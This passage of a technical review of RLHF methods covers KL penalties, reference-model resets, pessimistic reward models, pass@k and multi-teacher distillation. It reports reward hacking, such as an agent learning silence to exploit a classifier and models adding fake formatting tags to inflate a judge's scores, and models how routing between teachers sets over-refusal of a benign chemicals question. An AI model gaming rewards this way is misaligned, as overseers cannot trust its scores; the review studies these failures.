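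With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then replied with nothing, and the classifier scored the empty replies as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget to start this pattern, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more empty replies. With 10 nats, it did the same less reliably. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the unmodified model's transcripts to those of the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and to those of the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

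A policy can show a behaviour every time and stay within 10 nats of the reference model only if the reference model shows that behaviour at least once in about 22,000 samples. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a persistently silent teacher appears that often in real conversations, and conclude that the agent was farther from the human data than from Mixtral. They did not check the data, and their evidence comes from only six agents, after they discarded a seventh that had earned too little reward. Their experiment supports the claim that reinforcement learning can amplify simple behaviours that an imitator fails to rule out, but it doesn't test whether reward-maximizing behaviour is usually simple.

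Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three hypotheses give one action probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and the only alternative 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The imitator assigns 0.5 and 0.3, and asks a human for help the remaining 20% of the time. If the set includes the correct hypothesis, which a suitable setting makes very likely, the imitator is never more likely than the person to take a given action. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a small KL budget also keeps the policy close to the person.

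The method requires continued human supervision. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the cubes of the probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum over time. Requests must therefore become rare, but a probability that fell as 1/√*t* would satisfy the theorem and still produce about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. The exact method also requires too much computation to be practical, and nobody has yet built a good approximation for language models. Keeping a policy close to human behavior may also limit its abilities, which matters when the goal is to outperform human experts.

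### Distance in states visited

An agent that acts over many steps can stay close to its reference policy at each step and still reach a very different outcome. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates this with a simulated diabetes patient. The true reward is the patient's health, but the measured reward also counts the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step has a similar distribution of actions, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

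They propose comparing occupancy measures instead. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(*y*)² / Q(*y*) − 1,

which grows much faster when a policy makes rare things common. The quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has a chi-squared divergence of 99 from its base. The policy that takes the one-in-a-million harmful action 38% of the time has one of about 144,000, although both are 4.6 nats away in KL.

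Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the measured and true rewards have a correlation of *r* across the states and actions of the base policy. They prove that, in units of standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) · ( measured gain − √( (1 − *r*²) · χ² ) ).

If *r* is 0.8 and the measured gain is 1, a divergence of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. A divergence of 4 lowers that bound to −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the base. This guarantee covers the average true reward and, unlike the quantilizer's, doesn't limit each possible harm separately.

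The table gives the median true reward from five training runs in four of the test environments. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
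| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run |

Every penalty in the table prevented disaster, but the action penalty barely improved on the base policy in the pandemic and glucose simulations. The state-and-action penalty recovered most of the possible improvement for glucose but little for the pandemic. In the traffic simulation, measuring states alone did worse than measuring actions, clearly with chi-squared divergence (−2.18 against −1.29) and only marginally with KL (−1.34 against −1.33). These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which Laidlaw and colleagues could identify only because they knew the true reward. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, penalize a change inside the network instead of comparing outputs.

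For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, the choice between actions and states makes no difference, because the whole response counts as a single action and the policy has no influence on which prompts arrive. The small chat improvement in the table therefore comes only from replacing KL with chi-squared, and it is within the variation between runs. The choice matters for models that use tools or hold long conversations, because each action affects what the model sees next. A penalty averaged over steps can be especially misleading for these models, because a small average adds up over many steps. An average of 0.01 nats per step comes to 10 nats over 1,000 steps, which is the smaller of the two budgets in the silent-teacher experiment.

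## Loosening, moving or removing the anchor

If an anchor holds a model too close to its starting point, developers can weaken the anchor, replace it with a better one, move it during training or remove it. These changes give the model more room to improve, but can also make it easier for the model to exploit errors in the reward.

### A weaker anchor or a better reference

The experiments on inherited flaws all changed something else along with the reference model. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) changed only the reference model and kept the starting weights and data fixed, but it measured general quality, not any particular flaw. The study used DPO to train two fine-tuned models, Mistral 7B and Tulu 2 7B, on 64,000 response pairs scored by GPT-4. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to the 804 requests in AlpacaEval 2 with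 GPT-4's own answers. The scores below are win rates, adjusted for GPT-4's bias towards long answers.

Mistral was trained with a frozen copy of itself as the reference model. Its score rose from 7.57 before preference training to 14.03 with a β of 0.1, the value used in two well-known recipes. The score was higher, at 16.25, with a β of 0.01, but fell to 12.36 at 0.005. Tulu's score peaked at 10.46 with a β of 0.02, and its output degenerated at 0.005.

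Mistral's answers got worse when β was lowered to 0.005, even though its ranking of responses kept improving. It gave the preferred response the higher probability in 49.5% of test pairs at a β of 0.1, 60.5% at 0.01 and 70.4% at 0.005. Liu and colleagues found that weak anchors allowed extreme changes in the probabilities of a few tokens, especially the token that ends a response, and the answers grew longer. A penalty on whole responses does little to prevent such changes in individual tokens.

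The choice of β also reversed a published comparison between DPO and ORPO, which has no reference model. ORPO scored 14.7 on the same benchmark, beating the 13.42 scored by Zephyr, a Mistral model trained by DPO with β at 0.1. With a weaker anchor, DPO reached 16.25.

Liu and colleagues then replaced the frozen copy with a stronger model. The table gives the best score across values of β.

| Reference model | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
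|---|---|---|
| None (before preference training) | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| Frozen copy of itself | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 15.37 | 11.17 |

Llama 3 was the much stronger of the two new references, scoring 34.40 against 20.55, yet Mistral did worse with Llama 3 as its reference than with a copy of itself. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference has to resemble the model being trained. Both successful pairings were within a family, since Tulu 2 is built on Llama 2, but four pairings are too few to establish a rule.

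In both successful pairings, the best β was 1, 50 to 100 times the best value with a frozen copy. An anchor that strong mostly trains the policy to rank responses as the stronger model does, so it works almost like a target. This may be why Mistral scored just below its reference model.

### Moving the reference during training

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, update the reference model as training proceeds. In a soft update, they blend a share α of the policy's parameters into the reference model after every step:

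reference ← α · policy + (1 − α) · reference.

In a hard update, the reference model stays fixed for τ steps and is then replaced with a copy of the policy. On a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, an α of 0.5 to 0.6 worked well for soft updates and a τ of 512 for hard ones. At an α of 0.6, each soft update keeps 40% of the previous reference model, so the original's share falls to about 0.01% after ten steps. A reference that follows the policy this closely slows the policy's movement but doesn't limit its eventual distance from the original model.

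A hard update makes the policy and the reference model identical again, as they were at the start of DPO, so pairs that had almost stopped contributing contribute again. Gorbatovski and colleagues also wanted to stop DPO from lowering the probability of both responses in a pair and shifting it to responses that aren't in the data. Both kinds of update reduced this problem in a small simulated task. With Llama 3 8B, updating the reference model raised DPO's win rate on a general benchmark by 10.8 points.

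The reference model can also be reset periodically during reinforcement learning. In *Scaling Up RL*, a report from NVIDIA, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in eight successive runs on about 136,000 automatically scored tasks. When validation scores fell or levelled off, they made the current policy the new reference model and cleared the optimizer's record of recent updates. Performance on programming problems dropped sharply when they continued the first run without a reset, but resetting allowed the model to keep improving. By the end, accuracy had risen by 14.7 points in mathematics and 13.9 in programming.

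Between runs, the team also added data, penalized responses that never ended, sampled more responses per prompt and lengthened the context window. Because each reset cleared the optimizer too, the results don't show how much the new reference model contributed.

### How far resets can carry a policy

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work out where repeated resets lead. The best policy in one round is the reference model multiplied by e^(*r*(*y*)/β) and rescaled. If that policy becomes the next reference model, the next round multiplies by the same factor again, so after *k* rounds

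π_k(*y*) ∝ π_0(*y*) · e^(*k* · *r*(*y*)/β),

where π_0 is the starting model. This is the best policy under a single penalty of strength β/*k*.

The table shows the results for the model that guesses 99% of the time when it can't answer, assuming each round reaches its best policy before the next reset. Admitting ignorance earns one point more reward than guessing, and β is 0.5.

| Round | Admits ignorance | KL from that round's reference (nats) | KL from the starting model (nats) |
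|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.42 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.12 | 4.32 |

The policy moves no more than 0.42 nats from the reference model in any one round, but after four rounds it is 4.32 nats from the starting model. The four per-round divergences add up to only 0.96 nats, because KL divergences between successive models don't generally sum to the divergence between the first and last. A developer who monitors only the current round's divergence will miss most of the movement. To measure it, the developer has to keep a copy of the starting model.

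Resets can therefore remove an inherited habit that a fixed anchor would preserve, but they also weaken the anchor's protection, because the limits from each round multiply. If one round can make a response at most 100 times as probable, three rounds can make it up to a million times as probable, whether the response is good or overrated.

### Resets against a weaker penalty

If several rounds have the same best policy as one weaker penalty, developers could lower β instead of using resets. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, tuning β separately for each method and using a larger reward model in place of human judgement. Compared with a fixed reference, resets raised the win rate against the reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B, from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen 2.5 0.5B. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the rate fell from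 82.5% to 82.0%.

No fixed β tried on Pythia 1B matched the resets. One schedule kept the original reference model but reduced the penalty to β/2 in the second round, β/3 in the third and so on, which gives every round the same best policy as resetting would. It did better than a fixed β but not as well as resetting. A run with resets at a β of 0.3 and a run without resets at 0.06 had similar measured rewards after 1,200 steps, but the run with resets had a clearly higher true score. The formula for the best policy can't explain this difference, so the difference must come from the path that training takes.

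Ackermann and colleagues think the path matters because it leads to flatter regions, where small changes in the model's parameters hardly change the reward. In their Pythia 1B run, the gradient jumped after each reset and shrank once the reward levelled off. As it shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses. Flatness and accuracy might go together because a policy in a sharp region produces many pairs of nearly identical summaries that receive very different rewards. If true quality changes gradually, the reward model must be wrong about at least one summary in each pair. A reset in a flat region keeps the next round close to responses that the reward model scores accurately, while a scheduled penalty still pulls the policy towards the original model.

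Their proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which language models don't have, and a reward model can also be wrong across a wide flat region. A more direct test replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the gradient. They ran it on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. The table gives win rates in percent for three sizes of Qwen 2.5.

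| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| Fixed KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient penalty, no KL | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The gradient penalty performed best at every size, which supports the explanation. Resets did worse than a fixed penalty at two of the three sizes, so their large advantage in summarization doesn't carry over reliably. Stopping these runs early may have contributed, because resets work best when training continues well after the reward has levelled off.

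In the summarization tests, moving the reference model changed DPO's results by less than two points in either direction, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues report gains. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that DPO benefits less because it has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to exploit.

### Training without an anchor

Another way to do without the anchor is to build caution into the reward. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) start with an ordinary reward model and use it to pick the highest-scoring of 64 sampled responses. They adjust the model to lower the scores of those picks relative to ordinary responses, while still requiring it to predict the annotators' choices. After many repetitions, high scores should remain only where the preference data support them.

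Pythia 1B was trained with each reward model to summarize posts, both with and without a KL penalty. Another language model judged its summaries against ones written by people.

| | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without | KL with penalty (nats) | KL without (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 40.2% | 7.2% | 9.2 | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic reward model | 36.0% | 40.8% | 11.6 | 114.0 |

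Removing the penalty ruined the policy trained on the ordinary reward but improved the one trained on the pessimistic reward, even though that policy ended up 114 nats from its reference. A large divergence therefore doesn't prove reward hacking. The best score without an anchor was only 0.6 points above the best with one, so Xu and colleagues' method is more a substitute for the anchor than a large improvement on it. Their test covers only one small model and one main task.

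The argument for dropping the penalty is strongest when a program can check the answer. A learned reward model is most reliable on responses like those it was trained on, so moving away from them is risky. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one stays just as accurate however far the policy moves. Ackermann and colleagues compared the two situations on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. With automatic checking, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 52.1% without a KL penalty and 44.2% with one, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about 72% or 73% either way. They hadn't tuned β for these runs, so the smaller model may have scored lower with the penalty only because its anchor was too strong.

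They then replaced the correctness check with a small language model that scored each answer after seeing the correct solution. The larger Qwen model fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty and rose to 55.5% with one. Models trained without a penalty learned to raise their scores from the judge by adding extra brackets and made-up formatting tags. So even when a judge sees the correct solution, its reward isn't safe to optimize without restraint.

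Training can also break down when the rewards are checkable. Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, taught a small vision-language model to answer questions about the positions and sizes of objects in videos. Training collapsed when they removed the KL penalty, but keeping it with a β of only 0.0001 prevented this. Their evidence is a single pair of reward curves, and they suggest the problem may be specific to their task.

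*Scaling Up RL* uses the same tiny β for a related reason. Without the KL penalty, the policy's outputs soon lost their variety, which left little contrast between them to learn from. The paper argues that teams who drop the penalty often start from a base model, whereas its own model could already reason coherently and so had more ability to lose. But the penalty was only one of several stabilizers, since two other techniques also preserved variety.

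With a penalty coefficient β of 0.0001, a one-point reward advantage can shift the log-odds between two responses by 10,000 nats. The penalty therefore places almost no limit on the optimal policy, so its benefit must come from stabilizing the training steps. A model trained with such a penalty may not have stayed close to a trusted reference.

### The starting model as a yardstick

Once the anchor is weak or gone, the natural question is how much training has added to the starting model. The answer can depend on how many attempts each model gets. For tasks with checkable answers, researchers often use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* sampled attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its expected score on that problem is

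pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose a starting model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test on each attempt, while the trained model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 60% and the starting model 2%. The starting model moves ahead at 46 attempts, and with 256 it solves 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ = 99.4% of the problems, while the trained model still solves 60%.

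The right *k* depends on the use. A programmer with reliable tests can sample 256 programs and keep one that passes, but someone asking for medical advice usually reads one answer. The formula applies to failures too. A model that gives dangerous instructions in 2% of attempts will almost certainly give them to a person who tries 256 times, even though a test with one attempt per prompt would make it look fairly safe.

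### The dispute over exceeding the base model

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, using pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in *k* attempts. The tests covered Qwen 2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, and other open models on programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

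A model can reach a correct number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The programming results are harder to attribute to luck, because a program has to pass every test. The base model also already gave a fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, though this check covered only two problems.

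They conclude that training had made existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. This fits how the method works, since a problem that the model never solves in its samples produces no reward to learn from, and raising the probability of the usual solutions can lower that of rare ones. If training lowers the success rate on a problem from 1% to 0.1%, one-attempt accuracy hardly changes, but pass@256 falls from 92% to 23%. In one of their runs, one-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 declined.

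A KL penalty didn't prevent the loss of solutions. With a β of 0.001, one-attempt accuracy was similar to accuracy without the penalty, but pass@128 was much lower. Sampling the trained model at a higher temperature, to match the base model's variety, recovered only part of the loss. By contrast, a model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions beat its base model at every *k*.

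In this dispute, going "beyond the base model" means solving problems that the base model fails to solve in the same number of attempts. It doesn't mean producing solutions with zero probability under the base model, of which there are almost none. If a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Training that raises its success rate to one in 20 would then usually appear to have taken it beyond the base model, though the base model would almost certainly have solved the problem within 10,000 attempts. For solutions that start at a probability of one in a trillion, the distinction between finding something new and making something rare more common has little practical meaning.

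The prolonged training in *Scaling Up RL* is one reply to Yue and colleagues, who suggested longer training as a possible way forward. But its reported gains are in average single-attempt performance, so they can't show whether the model solved problems that were out of reach before. The largest gain, 54.8 points on logic puzzles, came partly from learning to put answers in the required format. The model often made little progress on the harder puzzle types, which *Scaling Up RL* attributes to missing skills or knowledge that more fine-tuning data might supply.

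Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) reply more directly in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They first give a model 256 attempts at each training problem and sort the problems by when the first correct answer appears. They then pick ten problems that the model solves only after many attempts and ten that are just out of its reach, and fine-tune it on a teacher's solutions to them. Finally, they run ordinary GRPO on a range of problems suited to the model's current level. After three rounds of this on each of five open models, average pass@256 on three mathematics tests was 9.8 points higher than for the starting models. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it was 0.5 points lower than for the starting models.

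The starting models failed on 538 problems in total, and the trained models solved 226 of these. The trained models still failed on 350 problems, so they must have failed on 38 that the starting models had solved. Some results would change in both directions by chance if the same model took the test twice, but chance is unlikely to explain an imbalance as large as 226 to 38.

The teacher's solutions brought in outside knowledge, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone expanded the range of problems the models could solve. Some starting scores were also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B was built for reasoning, yet it solved only 15.2% of the competition problems in MATH500 on its first attempt. Part of such a model's improvement could have come from learning to finish its answers or format them properly.

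Cai and colleagues' comparison includes an exception to Yue and colleagues' 2025 finding. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with no teacher, raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly above the 33.3% that the curriculum reached. Across the five models, its average effect ranged from a gain of 14 points to a loss of 15, so the starting model and the training recipe both matter. Yue and colleagues measured what particular recipes did to modestly sized open models. Their result doesn't set a limit for current systems, which can combine far more reinforcement learning with teacher models and new data.

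## Specialist models as the standard for a general model

Comparing a trained model with its starting model shows how much training has added, but not how much more was possible. Developers often estimate this with specialist models. If a mathematics specialist scores 80 and a general model of the same size and design scores 74, that design can evidently reach 80. The general model must share its parameters among mathematics, programming, conversation and safety, and improving one of these can make another worse. A specialist avoids these trade-offs, so its score looks like a measure of what is achievable.

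Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, using five specialists trained from one model that handles text and images. They also fine-tuned a pooled model on examples from several domains at once. The table groups scores on 19 benchmarks by domain. "Embodied" tasks concern acting in physical space.

| | Maths and science | Image questions | Documents | Interfaces | Embodied | Average |
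|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.3 | 58.2 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 51.0 | 58.1 |
| Pooled model | 64.7 | 59.7 | 76.0 | 77.3 | 51.5 | 65.9 |
| Maths and science specialist | 72.9 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 15.9 | 51.5 | 56.0 |
| Best specialist in each domain | 72.9 | 66.4 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 56.0 | 70.9 |
| Specialists merged | 67.5 | 62.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 54.3 | 67.6 |
| Merged, then distilled | 71.0 | 64.9 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 57.1 | 69.8 |

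Each specialist beat the pooled model in its own domain, by between 2.4 and 8.2 points. Competition between domains can't explain the whole gap, because every specialist's training ended with reinforcement learning, while the pooled model had only fine-tuning. The document specialist had also been trained on the other domains, since it started from the pooled model.

In addition, no existing model achieves all five of the best scores. The maths and science specialist fell to 15.9 on interfaces, far below the base model, and the best single specialist averaged 68.4. The five scores show that each level is possible separately, but not that one model can reach all of them.

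### Measuring the shortfall

Suppose the starting model scores B in some domain, the specialist T and the general model S. Researchers use three measures:

shortfall = T − S,

share of the specialist's score = S / T,

recovery = (S − B) / (T − B).

These measures can give very different impressions of the same result. In one test in *Branch and Consolidate*, on business tasks that require tools, the starting model scored 72.90, the specialist 74.56, and a model from ordinary multi-teacher distillation 69.26. The distilled model scored 5.3 points below the specialist, or 92.9% of the specialist's score. Its recovery is −219%, because relative to the starting model it lost 3.64 points while the specialist gained only 1.66.

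Small gains make the recovery ratio unstable, so *Branch and Consolidate* averages the gains over all six domains before dividing, which gives 97.0% for its best student. This figure includes a surplus of 1.27 points by which the student beat the perception specialist, one of its six teachers. If we count the surplus as zero, recovery falls to 91.1%. If we instead average the six separate ratios, it rises to 100.4%, although the student trails the other five teachers.

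The share of the gap that a model closes depends on the starting score as well as the specialist's. Chang and colleagues first merged their specialists by averaging the changes training made to their parameters, then distilled the merged model for 50 updates. They report that distillation closed 67% of the gap between the merged model and the best specialists. Measured from the base model instead, the figure is about 91%. The 97.0% in *Branch and Consolidate* is also measured from the model that the specialists branched from, so 91% is the fairer comparison. It is still an imperfect one, because the two studies used different models and tests.

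### How multi-teacher distillation works

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation trains a general model to match specialists, rather than only judging it against them. Developers first train several specialists from the same starting model. For *Motif 3*, they trained six with GRPO and a seventh, for software engineering, on solutions whose code had passed its tests. They divided 13 kinds of scored task among the six GRPO runs, partly because mixing unrelated rewards in one run would link faults that otherwise stay separate.

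Next, they route each prompt to one teacher, usually according to its domain, and that teacher scores the student's response. If *s* is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and *k* is the teacher for that prompt, the loss for one response is

loss = Σ KL( π(· | *s*) ‖ π_k(· | *s*) ),

where the sum runs over the positions in the response. Training averages this over prompts and over the student's own responses.

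*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes an exact version that compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for all 196,608 tokens in the vocabulary at every position. Motif's developers used only the token that the student chose. Their signal is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for that token to the student's. If the student gave the token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the signal is ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and training makes the token more probable. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the signal is about −1.39, and training makes it less probable. On average, this signal pushes the student in the same direction as the exact version, but it is noisier.

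The student writes the responses because it will have to continue from its own mistakes when people use it, and text written by a teacher rarely contains those mistakes. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) tested whether this matters for safety, using a teacher whose pretraining included safety and a student with standard pretraining. Distillation on the student's responses brought the student's resistance to attacks closest to the teacher's and largely preserved its usefulness. Distillation on the teacher's responses could leave the student less robust than ordinary safety training did.

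### What the alignment specialists learn

Judging by their names, Solar Open 2's alignment specialists are meant to handle harmful requests (safety), decline to answer without a reliable basis (abstention) and write replies that people prefer (human preference). According to the report, all twelve specialists were trained the same way, with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The report explains in detail how the team built tasks for the agent specialists, but doesn't define a safe reply or a justified abstention.

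Whether a specialist is a suitable standard also depends on local norms. In a blind comparison on 835 turns of Korean conversation, Solar Open 2 had its widest leads over DeepSeek-V4-Flash in alignment, honesty and safety. Its developers attribute this to cultural knowledge, such as knowing which requests count as harmful in Korea. A safety specialist trained to Korean norms would be a questionable standard for a model used elsewhere.

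*Motif 3* is more explicit about abstention. One teacher covers both long documents and abstention, and a judge model gives its answers a reward of 1 if correct, 0.666 if partly correct, 0.333 for not attempting an answer and 0 if wrong. Leaving partial answers aside, a model with a probability *p* of being right receives an average reward of *p* for answering and 0.333 for abstaining, so answering is better rewarded whenever *p* is above one third. A teacher that learned this rule perfectly would answer some questions with only slightly more than a one-in-three chance of being right, and a student that copied it would show no shortfall when compared with the teacher.

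Readers can't calculate the actual shortfall for either model because the main results tables in both reports omit the specialists and compare the finished model mostly with other developers' models.

### Is the specialist a ceiling?

The distillation loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, which suggests that a student can at best match its teacher. Adding a reward for correct answers could have let the student outperform its teachers, but Solar's developers write that they "deliberately traded away" this possibility because they wanted to match twelve strong specialists and avoid giving the student a reward to exploit.

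In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) show how much a developer can give up that way. They trained a specialist for each of four kinds of logic and number puzzle, then used all four to teach one student. The table gives accuracy in percent. The results for trained students are averages over five checkpoints, so they include early stages of training.

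| | Knights and Knaves | Quantum Lock | String Manipulation | Countdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 57.50 | 46.58 | 32.00 | 42.50 | 44.65 |
| Ordinary multi-teacher distillation | 57.10 | 37.70 | 35.50 | 42.10 | 43.10 |
| Reinforcement learning on all four, no teachers | 64.90 | 43.91 | 35.90 | 46.00 | 47.68 |
| Reverse distillation | 80.70 | 59.68 | 39.70 | 55.00 | 58.77 |

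With ordinary distillation, the student came within 1.55 points of the specialists, and a developer who wanted to match them might have called that a success. The same student scored 14.12 points above them when trained with reverse distillation.

Reverse distillation gets there by keeping the teacher out of the objective. A program checks the student's answers, and the rewards determine an update *g*, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The method then compares the teacher with the model it branched from to find the direction *d*, of length one, in which training had moved the teacher's preferences. It enlarges the part of the update that lies along *d*:

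new update = *g* + λ · (*d* · *g*) · *d*, with λ = 0.5 by default.

If *g* is (2, 1) and *d* is (1, 0), the new update is (3, 1). If *g* is (−2, 1), so that the rewards favour moving away from the teacher, the new update is (−3, 1), and the student moves away faster. The new update is zero only when *g* is zero, so the teacher affects how fast the student learns but is not a target for the student to match. In one test, a teacher with 29% accuracy on Knights and Knaves helped a student reach about 88%.

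The result is complicated by size, because the student had 8 billion parameters and each specialist had only 4 billion. The specialists' scores therefore don't show what the student's own architecture could do. Reinforcement learning without teachers put the student 3.03 points ahead of the specialists. Reverse distillation added another 11.09 points, which is still a large gain. The method also needs a reliable way to check each answer, and no program can check whether a refusal was appropriate or a reply was kind.

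Students the same size as their teachers have also outperformed them, but by much less. The distilled model in Chang and colleagues' study scored 57.1 on embodied tasks, against 56.0 for the specialist. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, combined a mathematics specialist and a programming specialist by solving for parameters that would reproduce each one's internal outputs. The combined model averaged 61.1 over seven benchmarks, against 59.8 and 53.6 for the specialists, mainly because it was good at both subjects. Taking the better specialist's score on each benchmark gives a higher average, 62.8, and the combined model beat the better specialist on only one benchmark, by 0.7 points.

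Using retention as the standard can also lead to training that lowers scores a student has already reached. After the main stage of *Branch and Consolidate*, the student was ahead of three of its six specialists, and recovery was 91.3%. The researchers then ran a short refinement on the domains that still lagged. General reasoning rose from 76.76 to 78.90 and recovery rose to 97.0%, which put the student closer to its specialists on average. But business understanding and domain reasoning fell back below their specialists, so the final model was ahead of fewer specialists than before the refinement.

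Some developers treat specialist-level performance as an intermediate stage. IQuest Research's *Scientific Agentic Intelligence via a Science-Aware Loop* (2026) describes a research model that learns from several specialists and then undergoes further reinforcement learning on complete tasks, where it learns from feedback on outcomes instead of from the specialists.

### When two specialists disagree

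So far each domain has had its own best answer, but safety and helpfulness often apply to the same prompt. Suppose a user asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, without saying why. A safety specialist might refuse such requests 95% of the time, while a helpfulness specialist might answer them 95% of the time.

No student can match both specialists. If it refuses *r*% of the time, it falls short of the safety specialist by 95 − *r* points and of the helpfulness specialist by *r* − 5. These shortfalls add up to 90 for any *r* between 5 and 95. Every student in that range, from one that nearly always refuses to one that nearly always answers, therefore has the same average shortfall of 45 points, so the average can't be used to choose between them. Minimizing the larger shortfall would mean refusing half the time, which may be the least sensible policy, since the same user could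 get a refusal or an answer by chance.

In training, the routing rule settles the matter. Suppose a share *w* of these requests goes to the safety specialist and the rest to the helpfulness specialist, and the student can't tell the two groups apart. Treating each reply as a single choice, the student's best refusal rate under on-policy distillation satisfies

log-odds of refusing = *w* · ln 19 − (1 − *w*) · ln 19,

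because each specialist favours its choice by 19 to 1. Fine-tuning on replies written by the specialists would instead produce the plain average of their refusal rates.

| Share routed to the safety specialist | Refusals, on-policy distillation | Refusals, fine-tuning on specialists' replies |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 76% | 68% |
| 90% | 91% | 86% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% |

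The way a dataset is labeled can thus affect which requests the model refuses. If the labels correlate with a feature of the prompts, such as blunter wording in the safety data, the student may learn to refuse blunt requests and answer polite ones. It would then match both specialists on their own test prompts, but whether it answered a given question would depend on the tone.

Motif's developers avoid this conflict by training one chat teacher for both safety and helpfulness. Its training emphasizes safe replies to harmful or sensitive requests while preserving helpfulness on harmless ones. There is still a trade-off between the two, but the teacher's reward and mix of prompts determine it before distillation begins.

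Researchers have proposed several alternatives to routing by label, mostly for technical domains. Each would settle the disagreement over refusals in its own way.

One option is to follow the most confident teacher. *MOPD-Router* (2026) found that a mathematics teacher was the most confident of three at about 70% of token positions, and a programming teacher at only about 9%. The mathematics teacher simply tended to make more concentrated predictions. A safety specialist that had learned a stock refusal would also make concentrated predictions, so this rule could favour refusing for that reason alone. Rescaling each teacher's confidence made the average weights nearly equal, which roughly corresponds to the 50% row of the table.

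*Distill What You Trust* (Sun, Zheng et al., 2026) weights teachers at each token by how far each has moved from a shared reference model. It reports that specialists move farther, on average, on prompts from their own domain. If the reference model already refuses the chemicals question 80% of the time, the helpfulness specialist has moved much farther (from 80% to 5%) than the safety specialist (from 80% to 95%). Helpfulness then gets more weight because the reference model was cautious, unless the method's rescaling between teachers offsets this.

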